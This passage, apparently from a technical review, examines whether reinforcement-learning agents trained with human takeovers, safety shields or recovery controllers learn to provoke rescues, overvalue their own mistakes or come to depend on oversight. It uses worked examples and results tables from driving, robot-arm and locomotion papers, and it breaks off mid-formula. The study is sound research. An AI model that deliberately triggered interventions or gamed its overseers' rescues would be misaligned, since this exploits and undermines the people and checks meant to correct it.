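Li and colleagues tested the effect of long takeovers by asking the human to intervene less often and drive for longer each time. The agent's success rate fell to 0.397. They point out that fewer, longer takeovers make the cost signal sparse, as expected if only the first step of each takeover counts. But the human chose the length of the takeovers, so the result does not show that the agent had learned to seek longer ones. It also comes from a single run.

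Huang and colleagues repeated these comparisons with HAIM-DRL and got almost the same figures. The success rate was 0.397 with long, infrequent takeovers, and 0.02 with either a flat penalty or no penalty. These results add little independent support because they, too, come from only one run of each comparison, with a closely related method and the same simulator. In the main experiments, the human drove for 7,759 of HAIM-DRL's 30,000 steps, slightly fewer than the 8,369 with HACO.

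### Marking the mistake directly

Proxy Value Propagation, the method Peng, Mo and colleagues settled on, has no penalty for takeovers. During a takeover, it trains the critic to rate the human's action at +1 and the agent's rejected action at −1. These targets don't require a next state, which avoids the problem that made their earlier reward scheme fail. They also keep the agent from getting credit for provoking a takeover, because the target for its rejected action stays at −1 however well the human drives afterward.

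In their MetaDrive experiments, the resulting agent succeeded in 86% of unaided tests after the human had driven for 37% of the training steps. HACO succeeded in only 14%, with the human driving for 48% of the steps, although Li and colleagues had reported 83% for it. The comparison used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel and ran HACO fewer times than the standard reinforcement-learning methods, so success with these human-supervised methods may depend heavily on the supervisor and the controls.

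More recent work has tried to further reduce the need for takeovers. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports less expert intervention than Proxy Value Propagation in simulation, where a trained program served as the expert. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the agent itself requests the expert's help. On a simple test road, after 2,000 steps it asked for help only near the cones and a roadblock, and by 4,000 steps it did not ask at all.

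*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) applies a successor of these methods to a real vehicle. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and fell once the agent had adapted. By 80,000 steps the vehicle completed the route without help. Because the rise coincided with harder driving conditions, a lack of skill explains it better than provocation does.

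## Robot arms that credit their mistakes with a human's rescue

EGPO's driving agent received reward for every stretch of road it covered. A robot arm learning to plug in a cable often gets a single reward, when the plug is in, and during training a person may be the one who inserts it. The critic must then estimate how much of that reward to credit to the robot's earlier moves, including the mistake that made the person step in.

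*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a training system that many later papers build on. A person watches the arm practice and takes over with a 3D mouse when it goes wrong. A classifier checks the camera images and gives a reward only when the task is complete. Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card or assembling a shelf, took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and the arm then succeeded every time. Robots trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data had an average success rate of about 50%.

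Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly making long, infrequent interventions that end in success, because these cause the critic to overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable. They report no measurements of this effect, but a small example shows how it could arise.

### How a jammed peg comes to look valuable

Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a hole. The only reward is 1 when the peg is in, and the discount factor is 0.9. On its first step, the robot tilts the peg, which jams on the rim. A person takes over and, in three steps, lifts the peg, straightens it and pushes it in. With discounting, the push is worth 1, the straightening 0.9, the lift 0.81 and the robot's tilt 0.73.

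Without help, this robot frees a jammed peg only one time in ten, so the tilt is worth just 0.07 even if the robot frees the peg as quickly as the person does. The robot also has a careful approach that takes seven steps and always works, which is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. If the critic credits the tilt with the rescue, training favors jamming the peg over the careful approach.

As with the reckless swerve, the estimate of 0.73 is accurate only while a person is there to help, and it is ten times too high once that person leaves.

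In principle, HIL-SERL's learning rule avoids this error. Its critic is off-policy, so it bootstraps from the action the robot's own policy would take next, regardless of what the person did. At the jam, that policy would shove the peg harder, which works one time in ten and has a value of 0.08, so the tilt gets 0.9 × 0.08 ≈ 0.07. Langlois and Everitt proved this immunity for Q-learning, but it depends on the critic having learned the correct value of the shove.

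But the person has taken over, so the shove never happens and the critic must estimate its value, as with EGPO's rejected proposals. If the estimate is above 0.59, the tilt scores higher than the careful approach. HIL-SERL's data mix may push the estimate upward. HIL-SERL stores human corrections in two collections of data and the robot's own steps in only one, then draws half of each training batch from each collection.

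This would also explain why long interventions are the dangerous ones. After a short correction, the robot continues by itself, so the data record how well it does from there. If the person finishes the task, the data contain only human actions from the jam to the reward, and the critic has to estimate the value of the robot's own actions in those states without examples of them.

Some of the credit is deserved, though, because a robot that learns to lift and straighten a jammed peg as well as the person does can get 0.73 from the tilted position without help.

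### Finding the faulty steps

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, which adds a correction for this error to HIL-SERL. PACT divides each rescued episode into normal, faulty and human segments, and lowers the critic's targets only for the faulty segment.

PACT finds the faulty segment with a progress model trained on 20 successful human demonstrations of each task. The model takes as input the changes in the camera images and the arm's position since the start of the episode, and learns to output the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed. When the robot later practices, a faulty segment begins where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends once estimated progress has risen for three steps in a row, or just before the person takes over.

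PACT then looks at the moment of takeover and compares the critic's rating of the person's action with its rating of an action drawn from the robot's policy:

gap = max(Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action), 0).

The person has just rejected what the robot was doing, so a positive gap means the critic has the two in the wrong order. PACT subtracts part of this gap from the target of every faulty step:

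corrected target = reward + γQ(next) − w × gap,

where w = exp(−3 × steps left in the segment / length of the segment). The last faulty step gets the full correction and the first only about 5% of it, since early moves are less likely to have caused the takeover. With a gap of 0.2 and an ordinary target of 0.73, the last faulty step falls to 0.53 while the first stays at 0.72. The actor also learns directly from the takeover, through an extra term that pulls it toward the person's action and away from the rejected one.

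Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. The first four columns of numbers are percentages, and "human control" is the share of training steps in which the person controlled the arm. The last two columns show how far the critic's ratings of faulty steps exceeded the return from the rest of the episode.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Human control, HIL-SERL | Human control, PACT | Critic error, HIL-SERL | Critic error, PACT |
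|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85.0 | 95.0 | 43.6 | 19.1 | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insert a block | 73.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 32.5 | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67.0 | 95.0 | 35.8 | 26.1 | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Move an eggplant to a plate | 55.0 | 70.0 | 54.9 | 36.6 | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 47.2 | +0.060 | −0.152 |
| Average | 58.0 | 82.5 | 47.1 | 32.3 | +0.055 | −0.102 |

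Average training time also fell, from 81 to 63 minutes. On the block task, PACT reached a 90% success rate after 30 minutes, compared with 60% without the critic's correction and 80% without the extra term for the actor.

The critic errors are measured against returns that already include the human's rescue, because every episode in this comparison ended in success after an intervention. A critic that credited every mistake with exactly what the person achieved would therefore have an error of zero. HIL-SERL's critic rated the faulty steps even higher than that. PACT's critic rated them lower, which may be an overcorrection or may be closer to what the robot could have achieved alone, which nobody measured.

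The correction can also fail to catch an overvalued mistake. Suppose the critic rates the person's lift at 0.81 and the robot's shove at 0.7. The lift is correctly ranked above the shove, so the gap is zero and PACT changes nothing. But the shove's true value is 0.08, and the tilt still gets a value of 0.63 from it, more than the careful approach.

These experiments show that a critic overvalued faulty steps and that a method designed to correct this improved the results. They do not show that the robots deliberately provoked interventions or made mistakes because mistakes brought help. Liu and colleagues didn't vary what a rescue was worth to the robot.

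### Crediting the rescue on purpose

*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) takes the opposite approach to PACT. Its critic learns the return that each recorded episode earned, whether the robot or the human earned it, so it would rate the tilt at 0.73 by design. Yet the robot learned to pick up and insert a USB plug with 99% success after 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to master the same task.

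An inflated rating does harm only if it changes which action is rated highest. In this method, the actor compares its own current action with a recorded one and imitates whichever the critic rates higher. If a demonstration shows a person inserting the peg in two steps, which is worth 0.9, the actor imitates that instead of the tilt, which is rated 0.73. The 20 demonstrations at the start of training may therefore have protected the robot from its inflated ratings.

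That explanation is untested. Wang and Wang leave comparing their critic with an ordinary bootstrapping one to future work, so the speed could come from other parts of the method. HIL-SERL's developers also needed only two and a half hours for a similar USB task, half the time it took in Wang and Wang's experiments.

### Counting only the moment of intervention

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author as HIL-SERL, removes the source of the credit by using no task reward. The robot gets −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. In the peg example, the tilt now earns −1 and the careful approach earns 0. The robot earns nothing from the person's work, however well or badly the person finishes the job.

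The robot can learn the task from this signal only if the timing of interventions depends on the quality of its actions. A robot that never moves gets a perfect score of 0 unless someone intervenes because it is idle. Luo and colleagues therefore assume an expert who judges each action with a reference value function. The expert intervenes with a probability of typically 0.95 if their own action is better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and with probability 0.05 otherwise.

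The expert can be a better judge than performer, much as a passenger can recognize bad driving without being a good driver. Under these assumptions, and if the expert's own behavior would not trigger interventions, Luo and colleagues prove that

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min[V(best) − V(reference), V(best) − V(expert)] + δε/(1 − γ).

V(reference) is the value of the behavior the expert uses as a standard, V(expert) is the value of what the expert does when in control, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from them. Imitating the expert's corrections gives a similar bound, but one that includes only the expert's shortfall. RLIF can therefore do better when the expert can recognize good performance but can't produce it.

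Simulated experiments with poor experts support this. In the table, 100 is roughly the score of an optimal expert, and HG-DAgger is a method that imitates human corrections.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, interventions based on value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
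| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

When interventions are random, good and bad actions alike get the −1, and scores drop sharply. Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real arm. In 20 minutes, it learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

Removing the task reward still leaves some incentive to be rescued. Each takeover carries a penalty of 1 whatever its length, so an agent is penalized less for one long takeover than for several short ones, as with the first-step penalties for driving agents. RLIF's experts usually hand back control after a few steps, which limits this incentive.

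### When people actually step in

RLIF assumes an expert who reacts to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* tested this assumption with eight people who supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks and produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained a reference value function for each task to score the robot's behavior.

The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had made less progress recently. People tended to step in after the value of the robot's situation had leveled off or fallen over several steps. The researchers then built a model that intervenes when progress over a recent window is too small, and checked its predictions on interventions it had not been fitted to.

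| Model of the human | Share of predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to one bad action, as in RLIF | 11% | 45% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to stalled progress | 18% | 61% |

Stalled progress predicts interventions better, but more than four in five of the model's alarms are still false. The model was better at predicting which training methods would succeed, and ranked six of them in the same order as an experiment with four human supervisors. Neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned the tasks within that experiment's step limit, although both had worked on real robots when their developers tested them.

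For RLIF, this finding is partly reassuring, because people who step in after a stall will also step in when the robot sits idle. But the penalty comes at the end of the stall. If the robot gets stuck for 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty counts as 1 at the last step but only about 0.14 at the step where the trouble began.

This is more of a problem for PACT, whose progress model looks for a drop in progress. A robot that hovers over the hole without getting closer or farther away may never trigger the rule, so its critic would get no correction. PACT also assumes that the person's action is better than the one it replaces. For the eight people in *Q-OIL*, this was true in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and task, and 30% of human interventions left the robot farther from its goal.

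*Q-OIL* also contains the most direct evidence of what leaked credit can do. It gives a bonus for steps under human control to encourage the robot to explore where people have taken it. With a single critic, a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus adds 0.45 to the estimated value of the mistake just before a takeover. The method therefore adds a second critic that learns only from the task reward, and the critic that includes the bonus bootstraps from this second critic. The bonus then adds 0.5 to the value of a human step without raising the value of the step before it.

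The researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. Success fell as the bonus grew when the agent had one critic, but hardly changed when it had two. In a small navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck instead of heading for the goal.

This experiment comes closer to a test for provocation than PACT does, because the researchers changed what an intervention was worth and the behavior got worse. Getting stuck is also what makes people step in. But the researchers report success rates and don't say whether a larger bonus led to more interventions.

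### Lowering the value of what came before

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task reward and adds small penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order, to the three steps before an intervention. On an easy peg task, the robot reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and needed human help throughout.

A persistent need for help does not by itself show provocation. The penalties add up to about 0.1, while success gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.97, finishing one step sooner can be worth up to 0.3, so a rescue that saves a single step could outweigh the penalty. The penalty seems more likely to have helped by marking bad steps for the critic than by making rescues unprofitable.

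*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, uses a much larger penalty. It trains humanoid robots, which are so awkward to control remotely that even skilled operators hesitate or fumble after taking over. The penalty is 1 for each ordinary step, 500 for a failed attempt, and 500 at the moment when the operator stops fumbling and starts making progress. If the operator then needs 50 more steps, the states before that moment have a return of about −550, as bad as a failure. The steps after it keep their higher value, so the robot can still learn from the operator's recovery. Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

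*ReF-HIL* learns a reference action from successful human behavior. For up to ten steps before each intervention, it trains the critic to rate the robot's action below the reference action in the same state. In the peg example, the critic would learn to rate the tilt below a proper alignment.

But a ranking doesn't give the critic a value for the jammed state itself. The person can therefore mark a state as unrecoverable, and the critic learns to assign it the return for incurring the step penalty at every remaining step and never succeeding. Bootstrapping propagates this low value back to the actions that led there.

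On five real tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing a cable, the robot succeeded in 92% to 100% of tests without human help. HIL-SERL, given the same demonstrations, succeeded in 0% to 17%. Its developers reported far higher success rates, so these comparisons depend heavily on the setup and the training time allowed.

When the researchers removed all the guidance for the critic, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 47%. But the guidance also sets a lower limit on the value of good human actions, and in the one episode they examined closely, the critic without guidance rated the early steps far too low. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving good actions more credit rather than giving mistakes less, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

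### Replacing the human rescuer

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, include the cost of human help in the training objective, subtracting a fixed amount for every step at which a person intervenes. They then hand most of the rescuing to a program. It watches for the kind of stall that *Q-OIL* found people react to, using a risk score:

risk = (1 − V) × sum over recent steps of (expected gain in V − actual gain in V),

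where V is the estimated value of the situation, close to 1 near success, and older steps count for less. If V is stuck at 0.4 for five steps and should have risen by 0.02 each time, the risk is about 0.06 before discounting. At 0.9 it would be only 0.01, so the program is more patient near the end of a task.

Inflated values could cause a detector like this to miss failures, since a robot heading for a rescue would seem to be making progress. Deng and colleagues reduce that danger by basing V on a separate value function, trained beforehand on both successful and failed attempts. When the risk gets too high, the program searches its memory for a similar failure, finds a good state that the robot reached later in that episode, and steers the robot toward it.

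Average success across five tasks was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control was 14.6%, down from 34.3%. The share under human control excludes steps controlled by the recovery program, so it measures the reduction in the person's work but is weak evidence of how independent the robot became. The recovery program also stays available after training, so the 88% may include its help. Its rescues go into the robot's training data, where they can inflate the value of mistakes just as a person's rescues can.

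A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of this problem. It trains a scheduler to choose among the robot's own policy and two automated helpers, and penalizes the scheduler for each call to a helper and for the call's length. At regular intervals, the system makes the robot work without automated help for a while and measures its progress along a demonstrated path. If the robot passes several of these checks in a row, the unaided periods get longer.

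Average success was 90%, and people controlled only 0.77% of the steps. The checks keep the scheduler from counting a helper's success as evidence of the robot's own ability. But only the scheduler is penalized for calling a helper. The robot's policy still learns by HIL-SERL's original rule, with no penalty for the mistakes that make help necessary.

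## Shields and recovery controllers that make unsafe choices free

The Blocker in Road Runner learned to imitate a person, and the agent found dangers that the Blocker did not recognize. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. If the model is right, the shield prevents every unsafe action. But the agent may then have no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

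One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters. The inflow valve lets in up to 2 liters per second and has to stay open for three seconds once the agent opens it. That can add 6 liters, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93. The algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against an environment that always does the worst the model allows.

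### What an agent learns from an override

When the shield replaces an action, the agent updates its rating of the safe action that the system carried out. It also needs a rule for rating the unsafe action it proposed, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider two. The agent can assign the unsafe action a punishment or credit it with the reward that the safe one earned.

Suppose a car heading for a wall can either turn or go straight. Turning gives a reward of −1 for lost time and going straight would give −50 for damage, but the shield turns the car whenever the agent proposes going straight. If the agent attributes the resulting reward to its proposal, both proposals are worth −1, so always proposing to go straight is an optimal policy.

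The agent may well settle on that policy. Suppose both ratings start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The agent first tries turning, and the rating of turning falls to −0.1. Going straight now has the higher rating, so the agent proposes it. The shield turns the car and the agent updates both ratings, which brings turning to −0.19 and going straight to −0.1. This repeats at every later wall, so both ratings approach −1, but going straight stays slightly higher. With a punishment of 10 for the blocked proposal, going straight would be worth −10 and the agent would learn to turn.

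The shield removes the penalty for proposing a crash, but a proposal that the shield replaces can't be worth more than the agent's best safe action, because the agent could have proposed the replacement itself. An agent that hasn't yet found a good safe action can still gain from an override, much as the driving agents gained from an expert's skill.

Punishing unsafe proposals can keep an agent from learning the best behavior. In one experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The agent could rank several actions at each step, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route.

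Alshiekh and colleagues reply that crediting unsafe proposals "does not pose a problem", because the shield always turns them into safe actions. They add that the shield has to stay on after training under either rule, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. This position is consistent, but it makes safety depend entirely on the shield.

### Wrong models and new obstacles

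Suppose the pipe in the water tank example actually delivers 3 liters per second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 liters, and the tank overflows within three seconds. The mathematical guarantee applies only while the environment behaves as the model allows, so it does not cover this case. An agent that had learned to keep the tank half full would have had a margin for error, but the shielded agent had no need to learn that.

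A shield can also keep an agent safe but leave it unable to finish its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles in its path. Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and collided. With a standard shield that replaced each dangerous move with a stop, it halted in front of the obstacle and never reached the goal, because it kept proposing the old route. The agent had trained without a shield, so it hadn't learned to rely on one.

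Jin and colleagues let the shield simulate what would happen if it had to intervene over the next few moves. With one extra step of lookahead, the agent found a detour only about 6% longer than the best route. In another test, a closed gate opened at the third time step, and the standard shield did best because waiting happened to be the right choice.

### The reckless snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the shield is removed. Their agent plays a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own color. A player can also win by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield calculates each corridor's risk of leading to a collision within the next 15 steps and blocks those that are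 too risky.

To encourage one agent to take risks, the researchers gave it only 10 points for an apple but 100 for a win, with −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. They trained it in four ways, two of which included a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked, even actions the agent would not have chosen. After 270,000 training steps, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

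| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Shield blocks risks above 1%, no penalty | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Shield blocks risks above 1%, penalty of 100 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Shield blocks risks above 50%, penalty of 100 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

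The four agents played about equally well with the shield on, but the agent trained without a shield won the most games when it was off. That agent also avoided collisions better than the others in tests run at regular intervals during training. Under the strict shield, the penalty closed a little under half the gap in wins.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early to be informative. It punishes a choice that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent experiences the collision itself. The size of the penalty may also mislead the agent. Under the strict shield, an agent is penalized 100 for choosing a corridor with a 2% risk of collision, the same as for choosing one where a collision is certain. An unshielded agent would lose 100 in one of fifty attempts at the 2% corridor on average, so it could learn the difference.

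This is dependence rather than provocation. The penalized agents had no reason to seek blocked actions, which earned them only a penalty. They hadn't learned enough about the dangers. Results were similar for a more cautious agent, which earned 30 points per apple and nothing for cutting off its opponent, except that the strict shield with a penalty reduced its collisions considerably.

### Who gets credit for a recovery

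A shield that replaces one action is little help to a robot that is already tipping over. A recovery controller takes over outside a safe region and brings the system back, which may take many steps. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains such a controller alongside the agent. A safety critic, which first learns from recorded accidents, estimates the probability that each proposed action will lead to a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery controller chooses the action instead.

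The researchers relabel the data so that the agent's proposed action appears to have led to the reward and the new state. If the agent learned only from the executed action, it would never find out what followed from its own proposal and might keep making the same unsafe proposal. Relabeling is the opposite of Bista's advice to log the executed action. It also gives up the immunity that Langlois and Everitt proved for Q-learning, because the agent now learns the value of being rescued.

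Whether that is a problem depends on where the recovery leaves the agent. Suppose ordinary behavior has a value of 5, the recovery gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the controller backs the robot away to a position with a value of 3, the unsafe proposal has a value of 2.7 and the agent learns to avoid it. If the controller moves the robot forward to a position with a value of 10, the proposal has a value of 9, and with relabeling the agent learns to provoke the recovery.

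Thananjeyan and colleagues report that their method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's on six simulated tasks, and 3 times better on a real robot. These figures are for the agent and its recovery controller together.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that relabeling does not solve the problem of an agent stuck on unsafe proposals. Their concern is that a shield that is still learning may let through a dangerous shortcut that earns a lot of reward, and that the agent will keep proposing the shortcut after the shield has learned to block it.

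Suppose the agent rates the shortcut at 10. If it learns only from executed actions, the rating stays at 10 because the shortcut is never executed again. Relabeling moves the rating toward the value of the recovery, which could be 2.7 or 9. RECREG moves it toward zero regardless of what the recovery achieves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rating falls below 5 after seven blocked attempts, and the agent returns to its ordinary behavior. The recovery action gets a normal update, so the agent can still learn to make the same move itself.

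The proof that this works assumes that rewards are never negative, which makes zero the worst possible value. In the car-and-wall example, where turning earns a reward of −1, proposing a crash would be the best choice if blocked proposals had a value of zero. The same problem arises when ending an episode has a value of zero and continuing it brings steady losses. The average return in one of Goodall and Belardinelli's test tasks is about −21, so the proof does not cover that task unless they first shift the rewards upward.

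The two methods also estimate risk differently. Recovery RL estimates an action's risk assuming that the agent and the recovery controller will continue to share control afterward, while RECREG assumes that the backup controller will take over immediately. If the backup is good, more actions count as safe and the shield intervenes less often. In small environments, RECREG usually met its safety targets, and it traded safety against reward more reliably than Recovery RL. But since the methods differ in both respects, we can't tell from the comparison how much the zero value contributed. The shield also stays on after training, so these results don't measure what the agent can do without it.

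### Assisted return and unaided return

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, separate two quantities. The assisted return is what the agent and its recovery controller earn together, and the unaided return is what the agent would earn alone. Training with a recovery controller reveals only the assisted return, but they prove a limit on how far apart the two can be:

|unaided return − assisted return| ≤ 2Rβ / (1 − γ)²

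R is the largest possible absolute reward per step. β is the discounted share of time the agent would spend outside the safe region without rescue. The agent and the assisted system behave identically inside the region, so any difference between their returns comes from time outside it.

With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 20,000β. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so the limit is informative only if β is below 1%. At 0.1%, the two returns can still differ by up to 20. The researchers also can't observe β during training, because the recovery controller steps in as soon as the agent leaves the region, so they track how often the controller steps in.

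SafeExplorer modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard on-policy method that makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. PPO is designed for data in which the agent chose every action. SafeExplorer therefore leaves the recovery steps out of its policy updates, so the agent gets no direct credit for them.

This correction does not by itself remove the incentive to provoke a recovery. The update is designed to raise the assisted return, so rewards during and after a recovery still count toward the actions that came before it. If the recovery controller earned reward by walking well, the agent would have an incentive to stumble and trigger it. SafeExplorer prevents this by setting the task reward to zero while the recovery controller is active.

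If a recovery takes k steps and brings the agent back to a state worth V, it is worth γᵏV at its start. With γ = 0.9, a three-step recovery that ends in a state worth 5 is worth 3.6. If staying upright is also worth 5, the agent does better to stay upright unless the recovery ends in a state worth more than 6.9. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average recovery lasted 159 steps. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, reward after a recovery that long counts for about a fifth as much. As with RECREG, zero reward during recovery deters the agent only if it would otherwise earn positive rewards.

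The last part of the method teaches the agent to recover by itself. The agent learns to imitate the controller's actions in recoveries that succeed, but not in those that end in a fall.

The proof that the update correctly follows the assisted return assumes that the state alone determines when the controller takes over, so it does not cover the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, which react to the proposed action. With those shields, changing the agent's policy also changes how often the shield overrides it.

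### Fewer falls, and what they cost

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane; Ant; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. Compared with standard PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep the number of falls below a limit, without a recovery controller.

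| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's relabeling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |
| SafeExplorer, including falls while training the recovery controller | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 | 2,698 |

The large factors apply only if a recovery controller already exists. They shrink to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 when the falls from training the controller are included. CPO had about as few falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, but earned less reward. SafeExplorer's clearest advantage in falls over both PPO and CPO is on Go1.

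The researchers then switched off the recovery controller and tested the trained agents alone. On Ant, SafeExplorer's agent earned a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls, while PPO's earned 299 with 939 falls. The best of the other versions of SafeExplorer earned 1,215 with 460 falls. On HalfCheetah, the leading versions did about equally well. On Go1, SafeExplorer's agent earned the highest reward without the controller, but less than it earned with it. At the end of training, the controller still controlled about 5% of Go1's steps.

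### A rescuer that often fails

Ant's recovery controller is much weaker than the other two. During training, 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. An agent that needs ten interventions in an episode therefore has about a 60% chance of falling.

On Ant, an agent trained with Recovery RL's relabeling fell more often than one with no recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent keeps entering unsafe states, the controller keeps failing to save it, and the agent never learns to avoid those states. The researchers transferred only the relabeling rule to PPO, so this was not a fair test of the original Recovery RL, which learns off-policy and uses a safety critic to decide when to intervene. In PPO, the rule makes the update credit the agent's proposed actions with movements that the controller made.

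The cycle looks like dependence rather than provocation. The relabeling agent also received no task reward during recoveries, so it had little to gain from them, and it lost the rest of the episode with each fall. Another version subtracted 1 from the reward at every recovery step, which penalized the agent for needing help but did not show it how to do without help. That version fell even more often, about 55,000 times.

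The agent needed to imitate successful recoveries to learn reliably. SafeExplorer met the researchers' standard for success on Ant in all ten runs, while versions that also imitated failed recoveries, or used no imitation, met it in at most two. Leaving recovery steps out of the update was not enough, because the agent then couldn't learn from them how to regain its balance.

Imitation doesn't make the method work if the recovery controller is too weak. On Walker2D, another simulated walking robot, weak controllers caused about three times as many falls as standard PPO and kept the agent from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before training an agent with it.

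## Asking for help too often or too rarely

SafeExplorer's recovery controller acts only when a robot is about to fall, so the agent has to lose its balance to get help. Designers can instead give the agent an action that calls the overseer directly, such as a button that requests a reset or a tool that sends a person a question. The agent can then get help without causing trouble first, and the designer can penalize the request itself.

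An agent that is allowed to ask for help may still provoke interventions. If asking carries a penalty of 2 and swerving brings the same help with no penalty, the agent does better to swerve. If asking carries the smaller penalty, the designer then has to manage how often the agent asks.

### When an answer is worth its price

An answer helps only as far as it raises the agent's chance of success. Asking pays when

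(chance with the answer − chance alone) × value of success > price of asking.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for success, and an answer would raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%. The answer adds 3 to its expected reward, so the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is 1 but not if it is 4. Once the agent can succeed alone 85% of the time, the answer adds only 0.5, and with a penalty of 1 the agent does better to continue without asking.

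If asking carries no penalty, the agent gains by asking about anything that might help even slightly, and if the penalty is too large, it gains by guessing. Misjudging its own ability can do the same damage as a badly set penalty. An agent that puts its chance of success at 85% when the true figure is 40% will value the answer at 0.5 instead of 5, and won't ask if the penalty is 1. If the designer gives a bonus of 2 for every question, the agent gains reward by asking even when it already knows the answer.

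### A robot that requests its own resets

A robot arm that pushes an object off the table can't continue practicing until someone puts the object back, so a person normally has to watch. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method that lets the agent call the person instead.

PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent can still get back from its current state. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent requests a reset. A person resets the scene and labels the agent's recent states as reversible or irreversible, which gives the classifier more training data.

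Labeling takes little work, because every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible. The person can therefore check the middle of the recording, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat. About 18 checks are enough to find the first irreversible state in a recording of 200,000 steps.

The 0.5 rule is fixed, so training can't teach the agent to press the button more often because resets pay. It could still teach the agent to get stuck, since a reset brings a fresh start. PAINT prevents this by giving any action that leads to an irreversible state the value

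(lowest possible reward − ε) / (1 − γ),

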